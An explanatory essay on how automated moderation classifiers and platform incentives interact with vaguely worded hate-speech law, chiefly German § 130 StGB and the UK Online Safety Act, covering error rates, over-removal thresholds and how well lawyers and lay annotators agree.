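# Automated classifiers and vaguely drafted law: errors, over-removal and political skew

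## What does a classifier have to decide when the law is vague?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an item, such as a social media post, to a category, usually by giving it a score. Online platforms use classifiers to find material that the law or their own terms of service forbid, mainly because of the volume of posts. Feerst, in *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, cites 500 million tweets a day. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) required large social networks to remove unlawful posts quickly. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), fully applicable since February 2024, sets duties for platforms across the EU.

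Both laws depend on other statutes to define what is unlawful. Many of those statutes use terms such as "incitement to hatred", which are clear in some cases and open to honest dispute in others. A court can spend months on a disputed case, but a classifier has to label the post lawful or unlawful at once, along with every other post that arrived in the same minute.

### Open texture, rules and standards

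In 1958 the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Hart used the example to show that a rule has a core of clear applications, such as an ordinary car, and a surrounding "penumbra" where the wording leaves the answer unsettled. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, applies the rule to a scooter. A court could fine the rider or let her go, and its reasoning would have the same structure either way. Hart called this uncertainty "open texture" and saw it as an advantage of legal rules, as Bix (1991) notes in *H. L. A. Hart and the “open texture” of language*.

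The American theorist Lon Fuller replied that the words of a rule may not settle even the core cases. Suppose some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Fuller argued that whether the rule keeps the truck out depends on what the rule is for. Schauer thinks Fuller was wrong about the philosophy of language but had found a real problem, because the example has force only if a truck, unlike a bed of poppies, is plainly a vehicle. Words can therefore fail to settle a case, or they can settle it and produce a silly result. Both problems arise in moderation. A post that repeats a slur in order to condemn it is an example of the second, since it plainly falls under a ban on slurs but removing it would be silly.

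Courts also have to decide how vague laws apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses a 1951 English case about a man who fitted iron wheels to his chicken coop and towed it down the road behind a tractor. It was an offence to use a "vehicle" on the road without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, but the appeal court held that the coop was a vehicle because the law aimed to protect road surfaces. Everyone involved knew English and knew what the coop looked like. On the encyclopedia's reading, the two courts disagreed over how to weigh Parliament's purpose against the principle that criminal prohibitions should be unequivocal, and more data about chicken coops would not have resolved that disagreement.

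Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A rule specifies in advance what result follows from particular facts, as a 50 mph speed limit does. A standard names a criterion and leaves its application for later, as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed does. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as ends of a continuum. It treats the choice between them as a choice about power, because a standard shifts the important decisions from the drafter to the police officer or judge who applies it.

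Legislators have decent reasons to choose standards over precise rules. Careless driving, for example, takes too many forms for any single measurement to capture, and drafters cannot foresee new ones. Precise rules also take more work to write, though standards take more work to apply. Criminal law limits how vague a standard can be, because people must be able to foresee what is punishable. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) explained this limit when it upheld § 130(4) of the Criminal Code, the ban on glorifying Nazi rule. It held that Parliament may use terms that judges have to interpret, as long as ordinary methods of interpretation yield their meaning in a standard case and people can recognise the risk of punishment in a borderline one. A law can meet this test without making clear whether borderline conduct is punishable, but a classifier still has to output an answer.

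### The wording of § 130(1)

The main German provision on incitement to hatred, § 130(1) of the Criminal Code, mixes fairly determinate terms with very open ones. Von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, breaks its first alternative into an act, a target and a manner, using an unofficial English translation. The speaker "incites hatred" or "calls for violent or arbitrary measures". The target is a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, or "sections of the population", or an individual attacked for belonging to one of these. And the speaker must act "in a manner suited to causing a disturbance of the public peace". In logical form:

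(incites hatred OR calls for violent or arbitrary measures) AND (group OR section of the population OR individual member) AND (suited to disturb the public peace)

If any of the three brackets is false, there is no offence under this alternative. The penalty is three months to five years in prison. A second alternative covers attacks on human dignity through insult, malicious maligning or defamation. The provision once named only segments of the population. BUG's *Revising section 130 of the Criminal Code* explains that an EU framework decision required Germany to cover individual members as well.

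The listed groups are the most determinate part, though von Cossel notes that even their boundaries are fluid. "Sections of the population" is looser. It can include foreigners living in Germany, according to a Federal Court of Justice ruling published in the criminal-law journal HRRS, but apparently not people on a boat off Italy. Hoven and Witting, of Leipzig University, quote a decision about a man who commented on a photograph of a refugee boat that the people on it should be shot. His comment fell outside § 130 because it targeted no part of the domestic population. In 2018 Maier proposed a partial statutory definition of the phrase on behalf of the right-wing party AfD, in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuchs*.

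"Incites hatred" is harder to assess. The ruling in HRRS defines it as conduct that works on another person's feelings or intellect and is both objectively suited and subjectively intended to produce heightened emotional hostility, beyond mere rejection or contempt. This leaves open how much hostility lies beyond contempt, and it requires an intention that the text of a post may not reveal. *Federal Constitutional Court Reverses the Hatespeech Conviction of Journalist* describes the case of a journalist who was convicted solely for the headline "Culture: A Jew?" on an article about a local political candidate, and whose conviction was reversed. In another case, also in HRRS, the Constitutional Court left in place the conviction of a former leader of the party Die Rechte, who had called the head of a Jewish community an insolent "Juden-Funktionär" and urged a boycott of Jewish organisations.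 Both texts draw attention to a person's Jewishness, so a classifier that processes only the words has little basis for telling them apart.

In its 2009 decision, the Constitutional Court said that "public peace" can be read in many ways, some of which rest on an intangible collective feeling of insecurity. It accepted the term in § 130(4) because the element works there as a corrective. Once the other elements are present, judges may presume a disturbance of the public peace, but unusual circumstances can defeat that presumption. The court's examples of such circumstances include remarks made in a small closed meeting and remarks that nobody could take seriously.

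Von Cossel applies the public-peace element of § 130(1) to a post that calls ethnic Germans "German potatoes" and a degenerate subhuman race that deserves to be wiped out and replaced. The post meets the act requirement because it calls for violence. It also meets the target requirement, because Germans are a national group and, at roughly 90 per cent of residents, a section of the population. Von Cossel still concludes that the post is not punishable, because in his view a demographic majority does not face the realistic threat of exclusion that the public-peace element requires. He presents this as a contested boundary case, and a lawyer could plausibly argue the opposite.

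Germany's Constitutional Court requires judges to rule out the other possible meanings of an ambiguous statement, for sound reasons, before they adopt one that leads to conviction. A classifier that picks the most likely meaning does not favour the speaker in this way.

Legislators also keep proposing changes to the section. The Bundestag's *Bundesrat will Leugnung von Israels Existenzrecht bestrafen* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, presented a bill to make denying Israel's right to exist a new form of the offence. Rath (2026), in *Strafrechtsverschärfung*, describes a federal government bill under which people sentenced to at least a year for incitement could lose the right to stand for election. If either bill passes, the labels people have already made will still reflect the old text.

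### Three kinds of system

The simplest systems compare a compact fingerprint of each upload with the fingerprints of files that people have already judged. Feerst gives the example of searching for copies of footage of a mass shooting, including slightly altered ones. Matching involves no judgement about new borderline cases. An unlisted file passes, and a listed file produces a match whether the uploader is celebrating the attack or reporting on it. Word lists do a similar job for text. Keydar and colleagues describe how these lists catch a slur even when members of the targeted group are reclaiming it, but miss the same slur when a letter is changed.

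A second kind learns from examples that people have labelled. Training adjusts the program's internal weights until its outputs fit the labels, and the program can then score new posts. Such a classifier can learn that "global bankers" together with certain stereotypes often signals antisemitism, even though neither is on any list. A borderline post will often get a middling score, but the score looks the same whether the law is unsettled or the training set contained few similar posts.

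Large language models (LLMs) are the newest kind of classifier. A company can give the model its policy, or a statute, as plain text and ask whether a post violates it. Meta, which owns Facebook, announced in May 2025 that it was testing LLMs trained on its Community Standards, and reported that they outperformed humans in some policy areas. LLMs handle context far better than word lists do. On borderline cases, they give a verdict and, if asked, reasons for it. Keydar and colleagues warn that these reasons only make the verdict seem explainable, and that it may follow implicit standards from training that differ from the written policy. One prompt they take from online tutorials tells the model to look for hate speech without defining it. Von Cossel's most basic test prompt allowed only two replies, y for punishable and n for not punishable, so the model could not report that a court could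 rule either way.

LLMs' skill with coded language can also lead them to misapply German law. Under the case law in HRRS, courts may base a sanction on a hidden meaning only if it is an inescapable conclusion for the audience, not merely a plausible one, and they must name the circumstances that make it inescapable.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is a lawful post that the system labels unlawful. A false negative is an unlawful post that it labels lawful. The system acts on posts that score above a threshold, and raising that threshold generally produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. An invented example applies the same classifier at two thresholds to 100 posts, of which 10 are unlawful (a base rate of 10 per cent).

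| Threshold | Unlawful, flagged | Unlawful, missed (false negatives) | Lawful, flagged (false positives) | Lawful, left up | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 12 | 78 | 8/20 = 40% | 8/10 = 80% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 89 | 4/5 = 80% | 4/10 = 40% |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are unlawful, and recall is the share of unlawful posts that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of lawful posts that it flags, which is 13 per cent (12 of 90) at the lower threshold and about 1 per cent at the higher one. Accuracy is a poor guide when unlawful posts are rare, because a program that flagged nothing would classify 90 of these 100 posts correctly.

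Precision also depends on the base rate. If only 10 posts in 1,000 are unlawful, and the threshold stays at 0.5 with the same recall and false positive rate, the system still catches 8 of the unlawful posts but also flags 132 lawful ones. Precision drops from 40 per cent to under 6, although the classifier is no worse.

All these figures depend on knowing which 10 posts are unlawful. Testers rely on reference labels, the human judgements against which they score the system, and with an open-textured offence those labels are open to argument. Feerst's warning applies here, "Don't confuse a subjectivity problem for an accuracy problem". Suppose lawyers would split on 5 of the 12 false positives in the first row, and a second labeller counts those 5 as unlawful. Precision becomes 13/20, or 65 per cent, and recall 13/15, or 87 per cent, although the classifier's output has not changed.

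### From statute to action

Six steps separate § 130(1) from a deleted post: a company policy, a guideline for reviewers, a set of labels, a score, a threshold and an action. At each step, somebody can replace the legal question with an easier one.

The platform's own policy comes first. Courts see very few disputed posts, so company lawyers predict what a judge might say and manage the risk, as Feerst describes. Companies then write their own rules. By Keydar and colleagues' count, Facebook's section on hate speech grew from about 50 words in 2011 to 1,600 at the end of 2024, before Meta cut it to roughly 1,300. Its core definition covers direct attacks on people based on protected characteristics, including disability and caste, and has no public-peace requirement. The "German potatoes" post, lawful on von Cossel's analysis, appears to violate the policy's ban on describing such groups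 as subhuman. Meta is free to set stricter rules than the Criminal Code, but a removal under those rules is then no evidence that the post was illegal.

Reviewers need an even quicker test. Facebook added its internal enforcement protocols to its public policy in April 2018, and the current text forbids comparisons with insects, viruses and particular animals. Reviewers now ask whether a post compares a protected group to cockroaches, rather than whether it stirs up hostility beyond mere contempt, because two reviewers are much more likely to agree on the answer.

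People then label texts for the classifier to learn from. DeTox, a collection of 10,278 German tweets, has labels for both general toxicity and specific criminal offences, and von Cossel reports that the toxicity labels outnumber the illegality labels by about nine to one. A model trained on such data learns from far more examples of offensiveness than of crime. He calls the result scope drift, meaning that the model shifts from judging whether a text is illegal to the broader question of whether it is offensive. Labels that do address the statute often come from laypeople. Two paid lay annotators labelled all of the 1,000 posts von Cossel used for testing, and a legal expert reviewed about a tenth of them.

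The score measures only how closely a new post resembles those that labellers marked. Developers may add proxies for context. Feerst imagines a platform that bans nipples in images except in breastfeeding, and a system that blocks an image when the model's confidence is above 95 per cent that it shows a nipple and above 80 per cent that it shows no baby. The presence of a baby is a usable proxy for breastfeeding, but it does not establish that anyone is breastfeeding.

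Setting the threshold is a business decision about which errors cost the company more. A score of 0.95 on a hate-speech classifier means that a court would convict 95 times in 100 only if somebody has checked the scores against court decisions, and few such decisions are available.

Finally, the system must choose whether to block the post everywhere, block it in one country, attach a warning or pass it to a human. Human reviewers who receive posts with scores in the middle band can consider the legal question if they have the statute, the surrounding conversation and enough time. If they have only the guideline, they will judge only whether the post breaks the guideline. Feerst points out that in most cases nobody ever learns what a court would have said. Mistakes at this stage therefore seldom lead anyone to correct the labels.

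## Why do vague terms and one-sided penalties lead to more removal?

When company lawyers manage the legal risk of a post, as Feerst describes, they weigh the consequences of wrongly deleting it against those of wrongly keeping it. A short formula expresses this comparison and shows why a heavy fine may have very little effect under a clear law but a large one under a vague law.

### The break-even probability

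Let p be the probability that a court would find a particular post unlawful. If the platform deletes the post, it makes a mistake only if the post is lawful, which has probability 1 − p. Call the cost of that mistake to the platform c_wrong: an annoyed user, perhaps some lost advertising. If the platform keeps the post, it makes a mistake with probability p, at a cost of c_miss. That second cost is the fine or damages, multiplied by the chance that anybody pursues the matter. Deleting is cheaper when

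(1 − p) × c_wrong < p × c_miss

which rearranges to

p > c_wrong / (c_wrong + c_miss)

If leaving up an unlawful post costs a platform as much as removing a lawful one, the removal threshold is 0.5, and the platform deletes posts that are more likely unlawful than not. If leaving up an unlawful post costs nine times as much, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. The platform then saves money by deleting even some posts that a court would clear more than eight times in ten.

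Vagueness puts more posts between those two thresholds. For example, 1,000 posts under a clear law might consist of 980 at p = 0.02 and 20 at p = 0.98. Under a vague law, 1,000 posts might consist of 900 at p = 0.02, 80 at p = 0.3 and 20 at p = 0.9.

| Law | Threshold | Posts removed | Lawful posts removed (expected) | Unlawful posts left up (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.5 | 20 | 0.4 | 19.6 |
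| Clear | 0.1 | 20 | 0.4 | 19.6 |
| Vague | 0.5 | 20 | 2 | 42 |
| Vague | 0.1 | 100 | 58 | 18 |

Under the clear law, the penalties hardly matter, because a miss would have to cost the platform more than 49 times as much as a wrongful removal before it had a reason to remove the 980 posts. Under the vague law, a miss that costs two and a half times as much as a wrongful removal is enough for the platform to remove the 80 posts in the middle, of which 56 are probably lawful.

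In the last column, where both kinds of error cost the platform the same, the vague law still leaves 42 unlawful posts online. Vagueness therefore produces mistakes of both kinds, and the penalties determine which kind the platform prefers to make. A low threshold for removal can be the right one. In *Content Moderation Online*, Chiao and Harel (2023) give the example of posts that encourage someone to commit suicide, where a miss may be terrible and a wrongful block loses only some permissible, low-value speech. They think wrongful blocks become the greater concern if governments tend to label their opponents' speech "disinformation". The problem with one-sided penalties is that the relative cost of the two errors to the company may have little to do with the relative harm to everyone else, because the user bears most of the loss when a lawful post disappears.

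The platform could also pay a lawyer to review the post. When a wrongful removal costs 1, deleting a post at p = 0.3 has an expected cost of 0.7, so the platform would pay at most 0.7, even for a lawyer who never made a mistake. If a wrongful removal cost 9, the same as a miss, the platform's best option without a lawyer would be to keep the post, at an expected cost of 2.7, and it would pay up to that much for a reliable opinion. A low cost for wrongful removals therefore also discourages careful review.

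### Rare offences and large volumes

This assumes that the platform knows p. It usually has only a classifier's output, and the classifier's precision depends on the base rate of unlawful posts. Suppose a million posts arrive, 1 per cent of them unlawful, and the classifier has a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 unlawful posts and 49,500 of the 990,000 lawful ones, so its precision is 9,000 out of 58,500, or about 15 per cent.

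If a platform knows nothing else about a flagged post, p is therefore about 0.15. A platform with a threshold of 0.5 would not delete the post on the flag alone, but one with a threshold of 0.1 would delete all 58,500 flagged posts, about 85 per cent of which would be lawful. To reach even 50 per cent precision at the same recall, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent.

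Chiao and Harel still think large volumes of content favour automatic blocking. Complaints and trials cannot keep up with 500 hours of new YouTube video a minute, and a filter that sometimes blocks innocent speech may be better than a system that leaves most victims with no remedy. They think this could be true even if each wrongful block is worse than each missed post.

Chiao and Harel acknowledge that their argument for prevention weakens as the rule gets vaguer. Canadian law defines assault as intentional touching without consent. A magic button that prevented every assault under this definition would also prevent a pat on the back or a comforting hug. The overbroad definition does limited damage in ordinary life because nobody prosecutes the hug, but blocking in advance removes the chance to look at the case and let it go. Chiao and Harel conclude that prevention suits tightly specified,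 high-stakes acts under stable and widely accepted norms. Incitement to hatred is high-stakes but hard to call tightly specified.

### The Bypass Strategy

A platform can also avoid uncertain cases by replacing the question of whether a post is illegal with a different one. *The Bypass Strategy* (Judson, Kira and Howard, 2024) describes how the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 encourages this. The Act requires platforms to run systems that reduce illegal content, but judging a post illegal means considering the speaker's state of mind and any likely defence. The paper gives the example of a man who joked on Twitter in January 2010 about blowing up Robin Hood Airport. A court convicted him and he did not clear his name until 2012, whereas a moderator or classifier has only seconds to judge a post.

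Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, offered a way to avoid this in its draft guidance. A platform doesn't have to judge illegality if its own terms of service prohibit everything the criminal law prohibits and it applies those terms properly. It can ban all sexual content without working out which of it is criminal, and delete anything in the form of a threat, even an obviously sarcastic one. Judson and her co-authors call this the Bypass Strategy.

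If the 80 posts at p = 0.3 are all apparent threats whose legality depends on what the speaker meant, then all 80 plainly violate a rule against threatening language of any kind. Reviewers would agree about them, a classifier would score them with high confidence, and the company would record all 80 removals as correct, even though about 56 of the posts were lawful.

Platforms have a second reason to write broad rules: the Act also requires them to enforce their own terms consistently, and a subtle rule is harder to apply consistently. Judson and colleagues use the offence of assisting illegal immigration as an example. A platform that bans posts which assist illegal immigration has to decide, post by post, what counts as assistance. If it instead bans all discussion of Channel crossings and enforces the ban with keywords, it will catch much of the illegal material and make few errors by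 its own standard, but it will also delete much discussion of refugees and asylum. Criminal law takes account of intent and defences because punishing people without doing so would violate freedom of expression, so the platform ends up restricting speech in a way the state could not do directly.

Judson and colleagues stress that "none of this may actually happen". They would keep the option because they consider it better than asking moderators to apply criminal law to everything. But they want Ofcom to state how much illegal content it will tolerate, give guidance on protecting expression under broad terms, and publish model terms that go no further than the Act requires.

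The final version, Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024), kept the option and predicted that many services would use it, alone or alongside legal judgements. Google, X and Humanists UK were among those who had warned that platforms would remove lawful posts, while the Online Safety Act Network and the Molly Rose Foundation thought the guidance set the bar for illegality too high and would leave harmful posts up. Ofcom replied that it would be inappropriate to treat very large amounts of lawful activity as illegal because a small proportion might be. That reasoning rules out something like the 0.1 threshold, but only for judgements of illegality. Ofcom also said it has no power to stop a provider from prohibiting whatever it likes, so a platform can get much the same result through its terms of service.

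### What happens when people face these incentives

Most of the field evidence on over-removal concerns copyright, because rights holders have been sending takedown notices to internet companies for more than twenty years. Fiala and Husovec review this evidence in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (2022). In a 2004 test, Nas posted an 1871 text by the Dutch author Multatuli on a website, with a statement that it was in the public domain, and then sent complaints from an invented rights holder. Seven of ten Dutch providers removed or blocked the text. Urban and colleagues later studied a large set of notices to Google and found that 70.3 per cent raised questions about their validity and that Google removed 58.8 per cent of the links. These figures don't give a rate of wrongful removal, because a sloppy notice can still point to a real infringement. For hate speech,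 Fiala and Husovec found only anecdotal evidence of over-removal.

They then recreated the situation in a laboratory with 148 students at Tilburg University. One player stood in for the platform and had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. "Yes" represented deleting a post and "no" represented keeping it, although the instructions never mentioned platforms or posts. Half the mazes had a solution. A second player, the "creator", lost 4 tokens whenever the first player answered yes.

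The game's penalties were deliberately unequal. Each item that the platform player wrongly kept added ten percentage points to the risk of losing all earnings from a set of five rounds. Those earnings were about 50 tokens, so each miss cost about 5 tokens on average. A wrongful deletion cost at most 1 token, and only if the creator paid to complain and the complaint got through a lottery with a 25 per cent chance of success. If the creator always complained, a wrongful deletion would cost 0.25 tokens on average, and the formula above gives a threshold of roughly 0.05. A player with no idea about the maze has a p of 0.5, well above that threshold. Fiala and Husovec also solved the game and found that an uncertain platform always deletes, whatever the truth.

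The students moved in that direction, but did not go that far. The platform players became less accurate with practice because they learned that deleting was safe. They got 28 per cent of their decisions wrong over the first 15 rounds and 42 per cent over the last 15, while the share of errors that were wrongful deletions rose from 59 per cent to 72 per cent. The creators learned to give up, and their complaints fell from 20 per cent of deletions to 12 per cent.

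In the second part of the session, about half the students played a version in which creators could appeal deletions to an outside body. An appeal cost the creator 5 tokens. A creator who won had the deletion reversed and received 8 tokens from the platform player. Creators now contested 44 per cent of deletions, and 75 per cent of cases ended correctly, compared with 58 per cent without the appeal.

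| | Without outside appeal | With outside appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful deletions, share of first decisions | 30% | 19% |
| Wrongly kept items, share of first decisions | 12% | 18% |
| First decision correct, easy mazes | 61% | 74% |
| First decision correct, difficult mazes | 56% | 55% |
| Final outcome correct | 58% | 75% |

Most of the gain came from the appeals themselves. The threat of an appeal made the platform players more careful on easy mazes but did not improve their accuracy on difficult ones. The rise in wrongly kept items was not statistically significant, but the formula predicts such a rise when the penalty for wrongful deletions increases.

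It is doubtful how far this carries over to vague law. A maze either has a solution or it doesn't, and Fiala and Husovec programmed the appeal body never to make a mistake. No infallible body exists to decide whether a post is suited to disturbing the public peace. In their theory, appeals also make no difference when neither the creator nor the platform knows the answer. The creator will not risk the fee, so the platform still deletes everything. Appeals help people who know they are right, but people often can't know this when it is unsettled whether an offence covers their post.

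### Getting the size of the penalty right

Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, use a simple example to examine how large a platform's liability should be. A piece of content is worth 15 to users, earns the platform 30 and does 40 of harm to others. Society is better off with the content, because the total benefit of 45 exceeds the harm. But if the platform has to pay for the full harm, it loses 10 by hosting the content and removes it, because it doesn't receive the users' 15. If damages are instead set at 25, the harm minus the users' benefit, the platform keeps the content. If the platform earned only 10, it would remove the content under either rule, and society would be better off without it. Setting damages this way is difficult because a court would have to put a monetary value on what users get from other people's posts.

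*The Economics of Online Copyright* (De Chiara, Manna and colleagues, 2025) summarises a model in which a platform first decides how much to spend on its filter, and a copyright holder then decides how carefully to check before complaining. Current law generally protects platforms that comply promptly with complaints. In the model, this leads platforms to spend too little on filters and rely on complaints instead, so they lose lawful material and also miss infringing material. The proposed remedy is to charge platforms for every infringement that comes to light, even if they complied with the notice, and to set the charge at a level that also reflects what users and creators would lose from removal. Copyright holders would pay a penalty when a court upholds a platform's refusal to remove something. Platforms would face stricter liability than they do now, but in the model there are fewer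 wrongful removals because both parties are charged for carelessness.

### Costs that push the other way

Removing posts also costs the company money, and the formula's prediction depends on how that cost compares with the cost of a miss. Spier and Van Loo argue that overly aggressive moderation threatens a platform's existence, since its business depends on people taking part. They write mainly about the United States, where platforms have broad immunity and often earn money from harmful users. If a miss costs the company a quarter of what a removal costs, the threshold rises to 0.8 and the formula predicts too little removal. Fiala and Husovec point out that Google disputes many requests to delist search results under Europe's "right to be forgotten", probably because complete results are what it sells. However, concern for revenue is likely to protect popular accounts better than obscure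 ones, because hardly anyone leaves a platform over a stranger's missing post.

Many laws also punish only systemic failure. Germany's NetzDG reserved its largest fines for this, and a UK minister told the House of Lords that platforms would not face penalties for wrong decisions on individual posts. That brings c_miss for any single post close to zero. But a company sets one threshold for millions of posts, and that threshold affects whether a regulator finds the whole system inadequate. A company that doesn't know how many misses the regulator will accept still has a reason to set the threshold low, which is why Judson and colleagues want Ofcom to specify a tolerable level of error.

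Legislators can try to raise c_wrong directly. Under section 22 of the Online Safety Act, platforms must have particular regard to users' freedom of expression when they choose safety measures. The European Commission's draft of the DSA included outside dispute bodies much like the one in the Tilburg experiment, with the platform reimbursing users who win. Either measure could offset the pressure to delete if the body in charge applies the law, but broad terms of service weaken both. Ofcom treats a provider's choice of terms as an exercise of the provider's own freedom of expression, and Judson and colleagues point out that appeals and accuracy targets catch only misapplications of a rule. They therefore don't help a user whose lawful joke breaks a ban on all threatening language.

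## Do trained readers agree on what the law forbids?

Appeals and accuracy targets can restrain over-removal only if someone can reliably tell which posts are lawful. A classifier's measured error rates are also only as accurate as the reference labels used to calculate them. To test how reliable such labels are for German hate speech, researchers gave the same posts to prosecutors and to people without legal training.

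### Turning the offence into questions

Von Cossel ran his tests on 1,000 posts from *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2022). So that lay people could produce legal labels, the paper replaces the question of whether a post is punishable with two easier ones. A post counts as punishable if it both addresses a protected group, or a person as a member of one, and incites hatred or violence against them. The definitions of "inciting" and "hatred" follow German case law.

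The scheme resembles § 130(1) but follows the 2008 EU framework decision, which sets a minimum that all member states must punish. It therefore has no category for "sections of the population", so a post against refugees in general is not punishable under the scheme, although it may be under German law. Posts in the dataset targeted foreigners and migrants more often than any other group. The scheme also omits the public-peace element, which the EU decision makes optional. Anyone who treats these labels as rulings on § 130(1) will count some answers that are correct under German law as errors.

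Volunteers invented 157 of the posts. Another 80 came from a search for posts that had appeared in court decisions, 88 from an initiative against hate speech, and 675 from an existing collection of tweets. Zufall and her co-authors measured how well the two lay annotators agreed with each other and with the lawyer who checked 101 of the posts. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is full. On whether a post targeted a group, kappa ranged from 0.52 to 0.70 across the three pairs. On whether the post was punishable, it was only 0.33 between the lay annotators, 0.43 between one of them and the lawyer, and 0.37 between the other and the lawyer.

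Most of the disagreement was about incitement to hatred, which requires a reader to judge how much hostility goes beyond contempt. Kappa for this element was 0.11 between the lay annotators, and 0.39 and 0.00 between them and the lawyer. The final dataset contains only 14 examples of incitement to hatred, so a few posts could change those figures a lot. The readers agreed fairly well on incitement to violence (0.56 to 0.74), which often involves a recognisable verb such as "burn" or "shoot".

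### Prosecutors and lay readers

Before labelling the full dataset, Zufall and colleagues tested their method on the invented posts alone, because German prosecutors who see a real punishable post have to open an investigation. Prosecutors from a cybercrime centre judged the posts under § 130, relying on their training. One group of lay readers received only the text of the statute, and another used the step-by-step scheme.

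*Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?* (Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall, 2025) tabulates the results for 150 of these posts. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and a perfect score is 1.

| Readers | F1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Legal experts | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Lay people using the step-by-step scheme | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Lay people given only the statute | 0.69 | 0.31 |
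| Random guessing | 0.51 | 0.02 |

The scheme raised kappa among lay people from 0.31 with the bare statute to 0.48, about a third of the way to the experts' 0.79. If two readers each called half of 100 posts unlawful, they would disagree on 34 or 35 posts at a kappa of 0.31, 26 at 0.48, and 10 or 11 at 0.79.

A model that reproduced lay labels perfectly would disagree with prosecutors as often as the lay annotators do. In practice a model can do somewhat better, because careless errors in both directions partly cancel out over many examples. But the model still learns any misreading that the annotators share, so if lay readers habitually mistake contempt for hatred, it learns to classify contempt as the offence.

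Lay labels also distort testing. On posts that the lay annotators misjudged, a model scores higher by copying their mistakes than by judging as a prosecutor would. A rising score may therefore mean that the model is getting worse at applying the law.

The expert figures show that trained people can apply § 130 consistently to most of these posts, so the law isn't hopelessly vague. But the figures probably overstate how clear it is. The prosecutors came from one centre and may share its habits. The volunteers were trying to write incitement, which probably produces fewer borderline cases than real arguments do. Prosecutors are also predicting how a court will rule, so they could all agree and still be wrong.

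### Few offensive posts are illegal

Zufall and colleagues drew on a collection of tweets, 425 of which earlier researchers had marked as abusive or insulting. Under 1 per cent of those 425, about four tweets, were punishable under the EU scheme.

The results are similar in *DeTox*, the larger German collection, for which Demus, Pitz and colleagues (2022) had six students label 10,278 tweets from the first half of 2021. Three students read each tweet. By majority vote, 1,115 tweets were hate speech and 131 were relevant under criminal law, a ratio of 8.5 to 1. Toxic tweets, at 9.63 per cent of the total, outnumber the criminal ones by about 7.6 to 1. Von Cossel's "nine to one" is slightly high, but both ratios support the same point. A classifier that flagged every hate-speech tweet in DeTox as illegal would have a precision of at most 12 per cent, even if all 131 criminal tweets were also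 hate speech. Examples of § 130 are scarcer still, because the students chose insult (§ 185) far more often than any other offence.

Neither the six students nor the researchers had legal training, and the researchers advise treating the legal labels with care. Agreement on criminal relevance was 0.94 in both groups of students, but because the label was so rare, this is weak evidence that they could recognise a crime. The researchers measured agreement with AC1, which they preferred to kappa because kappa gives odd results when one answer dominates. However, AC1 can be high even when two people never agree on which tweets are criminal. Suppose two students each mark 2 tweets in 100 as criminal and choose entirely different ones. They agree that 96 tweets are lawful but agree on no criminal ones. AC1 would be 0.96, and kappa would be slightly below zero.

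For *A Novel Dataset for Classifying German Hate Speech Comments with Criminal Relevance*, Kums, Meyer and colleagues (2025) gathered 765 potentially illegal comments, most of them marked as such by annotators of DeTox and another dataset. They added 300 hateful but apparently lawful comments and 125 written by a language model. Six prosecutors labelled 351 of these 1,190 comments and found 158 of them (45 per cent) lawful. Students and academic staff labelled the other 839 after a workshop with prosecutors.

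In the end, 648 of the 1,190 comments were judged lawful. Even if these include every apparently lawful comment and every machine-written one, at least 223 of the 765 suspected offences must also have been judged lawful. Kums and colleagues attribute this to the original labellers' lack of legal expertise and the difficulty of the task. Because they looked specifically for crimes, their percentages can't serve as a base rate for social media, but the figures do show how often trained readers reject lay readers' suspicions.

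### Mistakes and disputes about the rule

Training removes some of this disagreement. Kums and colleagues list pairs of similar-looking comments that the prosecutors judged differently. "Foreigners/Turks/Muslims out!" is lawful on its own, while a call to shoot all Muslims is not. Calling a named user a disgusting fat pig is a criminal insult, but calling someone a cowardly nobody who can only boost his ego through racism is lawful, because the law protects criticism of a person's ideas and behaviour more than attacks on his appearance. A lay reader may get these wrong at first but can learn the distinctions. The two trained groups reached kappas of 0.61 and 0.81 before they discussed their differences.

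Annotators still disagreed about some comments after discussing them. One comment expressed "infinite respect" for someone who had killed police officers and hoped for more such cases. Some annotators saw approval of a crime, while others wanted to know which killing the author meant, how recent it was, and what else he had written. Part of that dispute concerns missing facts, which legal training cannot supply. Kums and colleagues left such unresolved comments out of the final dataset. As a result, the remaining labels look more certain than the law is, and the posts on which a moderator would most want help are missing from both training and testing.

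In DeTox, each student labelled about 130 tweets twice, which helps to distinguish carelessness from differences of interpretation. On whether a tweet was extremist, five of the six students agreed with their own earlier answers at 0.94 or higher, but agreement between students was only 0.54 in one group and 0.61 in the other. Careless readers would have contradicted themselves, so these students had consistent but different ideas of what extremism is, as Demus and colleagues also suspect.

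The leader of a labelling project can choose one definition of a research category and retrain everyone to use it, but can't do the same for a criminal statute. The courts decide what a statute means, and they sometimes disagree with each other as consistently as the students did.

### "From the river to the sea"

Section 86a of Germany's Criminal Code punishes the public use of symbols of banned or terrorist organisations. In November 2023 the Interior Ministry banned the activities of Hamas and listed the phrase "from the river to the sea" as one of its symbols. In a March 2026 answer to parliament, *Strafrechtliche Verfolgung von Wortfolgen* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the federal government said that criminal liability for using the phrase still depends on the circumstances and is for prosecutors and courts to decide.

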